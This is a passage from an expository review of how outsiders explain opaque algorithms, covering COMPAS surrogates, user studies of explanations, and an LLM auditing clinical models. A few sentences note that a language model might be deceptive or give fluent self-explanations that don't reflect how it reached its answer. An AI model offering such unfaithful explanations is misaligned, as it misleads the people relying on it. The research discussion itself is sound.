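To look for a dependence on race, Rudin and colleagues first had to remove the effect of age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which the score falls in a straight line as age rises. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, would lie on a straight line. They didn't. The lowest scores fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. Rudin and colleagues subtracted this bent line from everyone's score and used four methods to predict what was left, with and without race. These are the typical errors for the general reoffending score:

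| Method | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Adding race reduced the error of all four methods by between 1.7 and 3.2 percent, and the same was true for the separate violence score. A noticeable gap between groups can also change the error only slightly. If two equally large groups differed by 0.2 raw points and race were unrelated to the other inputs, adding race would improve the random forest by about as much as it did here. For defendants under 33, being three and a half years younger has an effect of 0.2 points.

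Even a clear gap would not have shown that the formula used race. Rudin and colleagues lacked all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on drug use. If those answers differ by race, a model without them can use race as a substitute, as the investigator used pensions.

Northpointe replied that the published formula was an informal description and that its guide was not a technical document. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker took this reply as a sign that they were right about age. But Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin, Wang and Coker had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between the score and criminal history. Their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history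 may have come partly from using the wrong input.

Outsiders made other mistakes. Several researchers described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* explained that most of those questionnaire items are not used to predict risk, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledged that the violence score uses at most 26. Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint also criticised ProPublica for assuming that scores change with age in a straight line. The published version corrected this to say that ProPublica had used three age groups. Rudin and colleagues argue more broadly that nobody would have had to guess at any of this if the formula had been public.

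Part of ProPublica's case does not depend on the regression. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. This comparison uses only scores and outcomes, so it holds regardless of how COMPAS works, but its meaning is disputed. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself is racially biased. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age would be just as "unfair" by this measure.

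### Comparing the copy with what happened

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fits two additive models, each with one curve per input, to the same people and inputs. The *mimic model* is a surrogate that copies the COMPAS scores, and the *outcome model* predicts who was arrested again. Subtracting one model's curves from the other's shows where COMPAS assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support.

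The method was first tried on systems about which something was already known. One was a simple score for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. From data with 40 inputs, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other inputs a weight of zero.

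Another test used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 inputs, and the police said the score used eight of them, which did not include race or sex. The mimic model's curves were flat for the other eight, even though those inputs helped the outcome model predict shootings. When the data include the inputs a system uses, a surrogate can learn to ignore others that are only correlated with them.

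For COMPAS, the two models agreed closely about the number of prior offences but differed elsewhere:

- **Race.** COMPAS rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes supported.
- **Age.** COMPAS gave 18- and 19-year-olds low risk, although they seemed to have the highest rate of new arrests. The models also disagreed about people over 70.
- **Sex.** COMPAS rated women as riskier, and men as less risky, than the outcomes supported.

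Only 3 percent of the defendants were between 18 and 20 and 0.5 percent were over 70, so the age differences are based on few people.

The mimic model was also a poor copy. Its typical error was about 2 points on a 10-point scale, and neither a linear model nor a random forest did better. Training on another 3,000 scored defendants reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. This suggested that the problem was missing inputs, so Tan and colleagues devised a test for them. If a missing input affects the COMPAS score and also predicts new arrests, both models should make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three systems studied. The test can't detect a missing input that affects the score but doesn't help to predict arrests. An auditor would especially want to know about such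 an input, because its use is hard to justify.

Rudin and colleagues thought that Tan and colleagues had probably chosen the right kind of model, but objected that the missing inputs could distort any of its curves. The comparison with outcomes corrects for some of this distortion. Suppose steady work lowers both the COMPAS score and the chance of a new arrest. Without data on work, the race curves in both models will include part of its effect, and subtracting one curve from the other removes some of it. Any remaining gap could still arise because COMPAS gives work too much weight. That would be a legitimate complaint about COMPAS, but it would not mean that the formula includes race. New arrests are also an imperfect standard, because they may reflect discrimination in policing.

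Tan and colleagues deliberately included race in their mimic model. A system that never receives race can still learn a racial bias from correlated inputs such as income or education, and leaving race out of the mimic model would spread that bias over many curves and make it harder to find. The race curve shows whether people of different races with the same recorded facts tend to get different scores. ProPublica's coefficient is most useful when read the same way, though its broad age groups make it less reliable.

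### Equally faithful surrogates can disagree

When inputs are correlated, many surrogates can copy a system almost equally well. Suppose a lender's score equals one input, x₁, which has a correlation of 0.98 with a second input, x₂. Both inputs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how well several surrogates of the form *a*·x₁ + *b*·x₂ match the score.

| Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | R² |
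|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.95 |

An investigator who accepts surrogates with an R² of at least 0.95 could use any of these. According to the last one, raising x₁ slightly lowers the score, although x₁ is the only input that has any effect. A firm could publish whichever suits it best.

Researchers call the existence of many good but different models the *Rashomon effect*, a name that *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* traces to Breiman in 2001. The effect helps someone choosing a model, because they can pick the simplest or fairest of the accurate ones. It is a problem for someone explaining an existing system, because the system depends on its inputs in only one way and most of the surrogates misdescribe that dependence.

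One response is to report the whole range of results from good surrogates. As Rudin and colleagues describe, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) considered all the models in a chosen family that approximate COMPAS well, and looked for those that depend most and least on race. If even the least dependent model relied heavily on race, every good surrogate in that family would too, and the finding wouldn't depend on which one the investigator picked. If the range runs from almost no dependence to a great deal, the data can't settle the question. But the range covers only the inputs in the data, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing inputs.

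### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that nobody should use surrogates to justify opaque systems in areas such as criminal justice and medicine. If a surrogate matched the system perfectly, people could use the surrogate and wouldn't need the system. If the match is imperfect, some explanations are wrong. A surrogate with 90 percent fidelity is wrong a tenth of the time, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, or the system being explained.

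Rudin adds that even a surrogate that matches the original model almost perfectly may use different inputs, and gives ProPublica's regression as an example. Anyone looking for faults must also check two models instead of one. Rudin would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations".

Rudin also claims that there is usually a better option than explaining an opaque model, which is to use a simple one instead. On data with meaningful inputs, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, produced by a program called CORELS, is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of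 different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve their predictions.

People can identify some of the wrong explanations, but not all. Once the lender has made a decision, anyone with the surrogate can check whether it gives the same answer for that applicant, and discard the explanation if it doesn't. This removes every case where the outputs differ, but misses cases where the outputs match for different reasons. In the pension example, the check would catch 20 bad explanations and let 980 through. Rudin's figure of a tenth therefore overstates the problem of errors that people can detect and understates the problem of those they can't.

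The argument that a perfect surrogate could replace the system has a practical weakness, because a defendant, journalist or regulator who builds a perfect copy of COMPAS cannot make the courts use it. Rudin proposes changing the law to ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Either rule could make surrogates less necessary, but people with scores from existing systems would still need explanations. COMPAS is also an odd example for an argument about complexity because, as Rudin notes, judging from its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

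Sometimes the original system is more accurate than any simple model. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, although some kinds of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy. For language models the gap can be wide. In some of Gajcin and colleagues' tests, the extracted rules matched a language model's verdicts too rarely to replace it. But if a surrogate fails to match a system, that doesn't show that every simple model would be less accurate, since one trained directly on the true outcomes might do better. Each task needs its own test of whether the opaque system is worth using.

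Auditors would still need surrogates even if better models were available. The CORELS rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, but they don't describe it. COMPAS was right about 65 percent of defendants in ProPublica's data, and two models with that accuracy can disagree about as many as 70 percent of people. The CORELS rules would therefore reveal little about why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a high score. Judges also need to know what the score leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge and that many judges may not realise this.

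Rudin's objection is therefore strongest against an organisation that could use an interpretable model but chooses an opaque one and adds a surrogate. It is weaker against an outsider who has no other way to study the system, although the surrogate can still mislead that outsider about why the system produces its outputs.

### Surrogates as idealised models

Some philosophers deny that an explanation has to be completely accurate. For example, a student calculating how fast a block slides down a ramp may leave out friction. No real ramp is frictionless, but the calculation still correctly identifies gravity as the cause, and the student can learn when friction is too large to ignore. Philosophers of science call this kind of deliberate distortion an *idealisation*.

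Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because physicists know where it fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues also adapt a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted a scientific model's properties into those known to match the real thing, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. The pension rule is known to match the lender's decisions for most current applicants, but the rule's prediction about what happens when a person joins a pension scheme is unchecked until someone queries the system. An investigator who presents the surrogate as "how the lender decides" treats that unchecked prediction as known to match.

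They concluded that a surrogate can explain reliably only if its limits are documented and the person receiving it understands them. An expert who knows those limits can use the surrogate to answer "what if" questions without help, but a member of the public who isn't told about them may be misled. They also complained that researchers generally avoided testing where their surrogates stop working. Johansson and colleagues' fidelity intervals have since filled part of that gap, but they cover only how often the outputs agree.

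*Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez, 2024) defends very simple global surrogates. Scientists often use "toy" models that leave out almost everything, and Páez argues that a toy surrogate can also help non-experts understand an opaque system by highlighting its most important inputs and their effects. Páez adds that a surrogate represents another model, rather than something in the world as a scientific toy model does, and that existing theories of understanding do not easily cover this. The defence works only if the highlighted inputs are the ones that matter to the system. People could easily understand a toy model of the lender that included only pensions, but they would learn something false about the lender.

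Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds to what he considers the most serious objection in principle, that surrogates merely rationalise, as people do when they invent respectable reasons for what they have already done. He argues that methods such as LIME work in much the same way as idealised scientific models, which can give people a high degree of understanding even though they misrepresent their subject. On this view, a surrogate does not have to match the system's outputs perfectly or use the same algorithm.

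This answers Rudin's claim that an imperfect explanation is worthless, but it doesn't justify every surrogate. For Fleisher, understanding a decision means grasping and being able to use information about the causal patterns behind it. The pension rule gets the causal pattern wrong, so it fails this test despite its 98 percent fidelity. Fleisher (2023) also applies idealisation to explanation methods that disagree. This seems reasonable when each method simplifies a different aspect of the system. But if one surrogate predicts that joining a pension scheme will bring approval and another predicts that it won't, at least one is mistaken.

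Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations. Like Fleisher, Sullivan points out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, so a surrogate isn't unacceptable just because it is false. The test is whether its distortions can be part of a successful idealisation or deceive. Applying this test means asking what the surrogate distorts and whether that matters for the purpose at hand.

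The one-rule copy of the lender's points model shows why the purpose matters. It checks for steady income and a clean record, which do affect the score, but leaves out savings and debt. It is a reasonable idealisation for a regulator who wants a rough picture of whom the lender favours and knows what the rule omits. But the applicant with steady income, a clean record, no savings and a large debt was refused because of the two facts it leaves out. The pension rule has higher fidelity, but it would mislead both the regulator and the applicant about what the lender takes into account.

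Outsiders often can't carry out this test. Physicists can measure friction and find out when it matters, but researchers studying COMPAS couldn't change one answer on the questionnaire and see how the score changed. They also lacked a full set of inputs, so they couldn't directly check whether a surrogate simplified the real causes or substituted false ones.

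## Do simple copies help people predict and understand an algorithm?

Even a surrogate that copies a system perfectly is useful only if people can understand it, remember it, apply it to new cases and notice when it doesn't fit. Researchers have tested how well people do this, but many of the experiments showed people the real model or a list of important inputs instead of a surrogate.

### What a mental model is and how to test one

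A person's mental model, or working picture of a system, doesn't have to be complete or consist of rules. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, drawing on the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. Someone who has applied to the lender a few times and thinks "they like savers" has a mental model of it.

A mental model is *sound* if what it contains is true, and *complete* if it includes everything that matters. "They like savers" is sound, because savings always add 4 points, but it is far from complete. "Steady income and a clean record are always enough" is unsound, because the lender refuses such people if they have a large debt and no savings. A short surrogate can give its reader an unsound or incomplete mental model, while a long one may leave out nothing but be too much for anyone to absorb.

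Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers test what people can do with it.

| Test | Example question about the lender |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will it approve this new applicant? |
| Counterfactual simulation | It refused this applicant. Would it approve the same person with savings? |
| Error detection | Which applicants does it misjudge? |
| Self-report | How well do you understand how it decides? |

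*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the two kinds of simulation similarly. In some counterfactual tests, people predict the effect of a given change, while in others they find a change that reverses the answer. Researchers also interview people or ask them to draw the system. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a workshop on these methods, cites a drawing study of voice assistants.

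The tests can give different results for the same person. Someone who believed the earlier pension rule would do very well at forward simulation, because the rule matches the lender's decisions for 98 percent of applicants. But they would fail a counterfactual question about what happens when an applicant joins a pension scheme. They might still report that they understand the lender well, because their predictions are nearly always right.

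### Exploring around one's own case

Edwards and Veale hoped that people could build useful mental models of an algorithm by trying inputs similar to their own case. Some websites already let people do this with their credit scores. Designers call such points of access "seams", because a seamless system hides its workings and leaves people nothing to question. Edwards and Veale accepted that the mental model would be partial, but expected it to help people adapt their behaviour and negotiate.

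Changing one answer at a time can give an applicant only a partial understanding of the lender's points model. The refused applicant with no savings and a large debt can find out this way what would bring approval. But the refusal stands if they give up their steady income, blemish their clean record or switch from an online form to a paper one. Income therefore looks as irrelevant as the form, although it is worth more points than anything else. If the applicant then built up savings but lost their job, they might expect approval but would be refused again.

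People also have trouble exploring how a system treats others. Edwards and Veale point out that people can easily vary their own record but struggle to invent a realistic one for someone else when the system draws on a long history of personal data. A loan applicant who tries only variations of their own record may never learn that the lender treats another group differently.

Edwards and Veale think the common worry that people would use such tools to game the system is overstated. For example, a prisoner who takes a course to improve a parole score is gaming the system only if the course does the prisoner no good.

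The evidence they cite for the benefits of exploration, a 1987 experiment by Berry and Broadbent on a computer-assisted search task, is weaker than the argument. Explanations tied to a particular case helped people complete the task more than general explanations did, even when both gave the same amount of information. This supports explaining case by case, but completing a task with a computer's help is different from predicting what the computer will do.

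Edwards and Veale also say that exploration can quickly give new users mental models as good as those of experienced users. They cite Eslami and colleagues' 2016 study of people's "folk theories" about social media feeds. But experienced users can be wrong too, so matching them doesn't show that new users understand the system.

### Trees and weights as copies of a neural network

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested global surrogates most directly, in *Rules or Weights?* They trained one neural network to sort wines into high and low quality and another to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, using six inputs for each. They copied each network with a small decision tree and with a linear model that gives each input a weight. They recruited 340 people online. Some saw the tree, some saw the weights, and the rest saw one or the other at random on each question.

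Participants predicted the network's answer for 40 cases and learned the correct answer after each one. The surrogate was on the screen only some of the time. In another 40 cases, they then tried to flip the network's answer by changing one input. The researchers labelled the network's answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that knowing about wine or mushrooms would give people little help. Each label applied to half the cases, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

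With the tree on the screen, people correctly predicted the network's answer for 74.8 percent of wines and 78.7 percent of mushrooms. When the tree was hidden, they scored 63.9 percent on both. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues take this as a sign that people absorb weights more easily than rules. It could also mean that some people ignored the weights and learned from the feedback, but people do seem to have learned something from the weights. Working from memory on the wines, those who had seen the weights scored 72.3 percent, compared with 63.9 percent for those who had seen the tree.

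These scores are low for such simple surrogates. The researchers chose cases on which each surrogate agreed with its network 90 percent of the time, so anyone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90 percent. Suppose a person gives the tree's answer on a fraction *p* of cases, and their departures from it are unrelated to the tree's own mistakes. Their expected score is

0.9·p + 0.1·(1 − p)

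A score of 78.7 percent on mushrooms implies that *p* is about 0.86, and 74.8 percent on wines implies about 0.81. People therefore departed from the tree in about one case in seven on mushrooms and one in five on wines, even though they could see it and it never required more than three questions. Some may have done so deliberately because they thought the tree was wrong. People using the weights on mushrooms scored 65.6 percent, which implies that *p* was only about 0.70. Both surrogates had the same fidelity on these cases, so the gap between 78.7 and 65.6 percent must come from how people used them.

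Neither kind of surrogate was better overall. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think the weights worked better for wine because the relationships in that data were closer to linear, while the mushroom data had more complicated patterns and its tree was slightly smaller. Earlier studies had also produced conflicting results on whether rules or weights help people more, and differences between data sets could be part of the reason.

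People found it harder to change the network's answer than to predict it. On the wines, people with the weights succeeded in 43.6 percent of attempts and those with the tree in 26.8 percent, even though the tree states the threshold at which its answer changes. People with the tree made smaller changes, and a change that only just crosses the tree's threshold may not be enough to change the network's answer. This matters for refused applicants, who usually care more about how to reverse a decision than about predicting one.

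In an earlier study, 24 students thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest why the task is hard. When shown the weights, some did rough arithmetic, while others only judged the direction of each input's effect on the answer. When they had to change an answer, some repeated a recent change. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into a computer model of their participants. On the wines, the model was right 73.3 percent of the time when it judged only the direction of effects, and 48.1 percent when it used rough arithmetic.

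The experiment doesn't show how much the surrogates helped, because everyone saw one for part of the time. A group that only received feedback might have learned nearly as much. The participants were also a selected group, since another 300 people, almost half of those who tried to take part, failed a simple comprehension test after the tutorial and never reached the main task. If the lender sent a surrogate like this to every applicant, many might not understand it well enough to use it.

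### Explanations of single decisions

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how well people predicted a system's outputs before they saw any explanations. They tested two kinds of local surrogate, LIME and anchors, along with three other kinds of explanation. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The systems were two neural networks, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000.

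In earlier experiments, people could often predict a system's output without understanding the system. A LIME explanation includes the system's predicted probability, so anyone who has the explanation for a case can see what the system predicted. Hase and Bansal therefore explained some cases and tested people on others. People can also predict well by knowing the truth about each case. The income network was right about 83 percent of the time, so someone who could tell who earned over $50,000 would match it on about 83 percent of ordinary cases. Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the network was wrong on half of them, which makes this strategy no better than guessing.

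In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the network would respond to an altered version of a case, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the network's answers for 62.7 percent of film reviews and 70.7 percent of income cases. The table shows how many percentage points they gained with explanations, combining both tests.

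| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Four kinds combined | 3.8 | 0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. Even that gain may be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two data sets. If none of them helped and the ten comparisons were independent, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would look significant. The intervals were also wide, so the experiment may have missed useful effects from some of the other explanations because it was too small.

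Grouping the results by type of test showed one other significant gain. Explanations that compared each case with a similar stored example raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points. These explanations came from a network that Hase and Bansal designed to make such comparisons, so no surrogate was involved.

One of their examples shows how an explanation can be correct and still not help. The network judged this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the network's answer to a version with "bittersweet" changed to "teary" and two other words changed. The anchor doesn't apply to that version, so it couldn't help them predict the answer. The network's answer changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses from students who had seen explanations of various kinds were right.

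### When people can see the real model

Experiments with models that are themselves simple give some idea of what a perfect surrogate could do for people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest of these, four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York City apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

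The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. For each model, half the participants could see the weights and half could see only the inputs and the prediction. A fifth group had no model. For each apartment, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so any differences between groups came from how the researchers presented the models.

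People who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw eight weights guessed worse than every other group, including people who saw none, so a full description of a system can be less useful than no description if it is too long.

Seeing the weights didn't help people make better use of the model. For ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average if they had accepted its predictions. Those who saw two weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw eight inputs and no weights, although they reported slightly more confidence in the model.

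The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models greatly overvalued it because they added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that weight had the information they needed to spot the problem, but they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see it. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment. In their third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before learning there was a model. Those who later saw the weights were better at correcting the model's mistakes than people who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out the apartment's unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The lender's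 staff might do better if they looked at an application before reading any explanation of the score.

People can correct a model's mistakes under the right conditions. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people with some experience of decision-making at work to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Participants saw the real model, an additive model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. As a result, it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds.

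The participants' typical error was about 99 rentals, compared with about 121 for the model. Unlike the apartment buyers, they knew from the start that the model had problems. They had also practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and had seen the true answers. Common sense about cycling in the wind probably helped too. They did less well on questions about the model itself. They correctly answered 48 percent of questions about its behaviour and 33 percent of questions about where it made its largest errors, compared with 20 and 17 percent for guessing.

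### Trust without understanding

A misleading explanation may still increase people's trust in a system. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 law students whether they would trust a system for bail decisions enough to use it. All the students had earlier considered defendants' race and gender as possible inputs and overwhelmingly wanted to exclude them, but the system used both. Each student saw either the system's real rules or one of three surrogates.

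| What students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the system |
|---|---|---|
| The real rules, including race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| A surrogate with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| A surrogate with none of those four inputs | 97.3% | 70% |
| A surrogate with past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each version had only about ten readers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1 and 88 percent is very large. The surrogates had nearly the same fidelity, and the students knew the fidelity of the one they saw. They had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. They mostly justified their answers by whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

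As with the pension rule, a forward simulation test would not expose this problem, but a counterfactual question about the same defendant with a different race would expose it if someone thought to ask.

Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore the system through a program that produced different surrogates on request. A student could ask, for example, how the system treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six said they would trust the system, which is close to the result for students who saw the real rules. This is the most direct support here for Edwards and Veale's view that people benefit from exploring, but six people are too few to confirm it. These students also knew enough about bail to ask about race. Someone who knew less might explore for a long time without finding the problem.

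People's opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to how much it helps them. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's answer. The combined explanations had some of the highest ratings but no clear effect on accuracy. For film reviews, the researchers estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range allows for a link between ratings and accuracy, but only a weak one. A lender that surveyed applicants could therefore get good ratings for explanations that teach them very little.

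### Letting the system explain itself in conversation

A surrogate is usually a fixed document, so people who don't understand it can't ask follow-up questions. Mittelstadt and colleagues drew on research in philosophy and the social sciences to argue that a good answer to a "why" question is contrastive, selective and interactive. It explains why one thing happened instead of another, leaves out most of the causes, and responds to what the listener wants to know. They urged computer scientists to work on interactive explanations that would help people contest decisions.

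Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model would converse with a person to help them understand the model. It would keep track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and offer clarifications without being asked. The person and the language model would each develop a mental model of the other.

For example, someone might want to know what the model counts as good writing. The model could explain that it favours flowery language, give examples, and set a short quiz to find out what the person has misunderstood. To measure whether the conversation had worked, researchers would use the same forward simulation test they use for surrogates, asking the person to predict the model's ratings of new pieces of writing.

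Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's cooperation, so they recommend looking inside the model instead when the stakes are high and it might be deceptive. They also acknowledge that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a system. Even a cooperative model may not know why it behaves as it does, just as fluent speakers of a language often can't state its grammar. Kim and colleagues hope that a person's questions could help both the person and the model work out the reasons.

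There is also no shared document for other people to check. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the path the conversation takes, so researchers can't easily reproduce it or compare it with another. It also warns that a language model can give fluent reasons that don't reflect how it produced its answer.

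Kim and colleagues did not test their proposal, but other researchers have tested parts of it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made a decision alone, then saw a model's advice and could change their minds. Some could look up explanations on a dashboard, and others through a chat. The explanations included lists of important inputs, the path through a decision tree, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for trying out altered applications. Because the experiment offered these together, it doesn't show the effect of any one of them alone.

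Compared with the dashboard, the chat improved people's understanding a little and increased their trust. But both groups relied on the model too much and often followed advice they should have rejected. This overreliance was worse when a language model ran the chat. He and colleagues suspect that both interfaces gave people an *illusion of explanatory depth*, meaning that people believed they understood the model better than they did. If so, a "what if" tool is not enough to protect people from overconfidence.

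Kruschel and colleagues compared a chat assistant with a fixed page of questions and answers in their bicycle experiment. The assistant used a language model that could run the prediction model and look up its results. They found no difference in how well the two groups made predictions, understood the model or found its errors. These are preliminary results from 42 people, so the experiment was likely to detect only a large difference. Participants also didn't use either kind of help much. They took the final test without the assistant, so it measured what they had learned, not what they could look up.

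In both experiments, the chat explained a separate prediction model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, instead studied a language model's explanations of its own answers, without any conversation. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

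The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time. Accuracy rose 6 points when the researchers had altered the question by adding background facts, but little or not at all when a language model had written the new version.

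The volunteers' comments help to explain this. They did well when GPT-4's explanation stated a criterion that they could apply to the new question, but they had little basis for a prediction when the question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention. Details that Hong and Roth describe as persuasive but not diagnostic sometimes misled them. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded from it that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

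A conversation might fix some of these problems, because a volunteer who was unsure about a changed condition could ask about it. But the answer may be wrong. If an applicant asks the lender's chatbot whether savings would help, it may describe the scoring model incorrectly, whereas resubmitting the form with savings added would give the model's own decision. If the chatbot can run the model it explains, as the one in the bicycle experiment could, it can show the applicant that decision alongside its explanation.

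## Does looking inside the system tell an observer more than questioning it?

Anyone who has a system's weights can usually run it too, so they can ask every question an outsider can ask and also examine the system's parts. In principle, they can't know less than the outsider. But the extra access may add a lot or almost nothing, depending on the task. Several experiments published in 2026 measured the difference by using an AI model as the observer. The model can repeat an investigation many times without remembering previous attempts, so researchers can change only its access and compare the results.

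### Auditing medical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang gave 32 models that predict how patients fare after a stroke to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. They had trained eight of the models on records from a large trial, using four kinds of model and two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency. The other 24 were copies with one planted flaw each. Some underestimated the risk for a small group of patients, some lowered the predicted risk when a known danger sign was present, and some had a sudden jump or drop in predicted risk at an arbitrary point, such as age 69.

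Astra could send made-up patients to each model and see only the predicted risks. It audited each model three times. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 calls to a calculator, and each call could test many patients at once.

Astra wrote a surrogate for each model, an equation that adds up contributions from single inputs and pairs of inputs. On average, these surrogates left 2.4 percent of the variation in the models' scores unexplained (R² of 0.976), compared with 4.1 percent (R² of 0.959) for surrogates that an analyst fitted by ordinary regression. Astra achieved the closer fit with equations about three times as long, with a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. A doctor could test an equation with 128 terms but couldn't understand it at a glance.

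Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed danger signs. A short program found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew which three kinds to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

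Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the audited models, 60 percent failed. Most of the failed reports described real features that were too small to pass, and some described behaviour that affected only certain patients. The remaining failures, 15 percent of all checkable reports, described something the program couldn't find in the model. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models with no planted flaw. Anyone using such an audit would need to check each report with further queries.

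A faithful description of a model can also include noise that the model learned from its training data. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unflawed models. Only 11 percent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent for pairs of inputs chosen at random.

The researchers then repeated the audits of two neural networks with access to their weights. The average R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. With only two networks, a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

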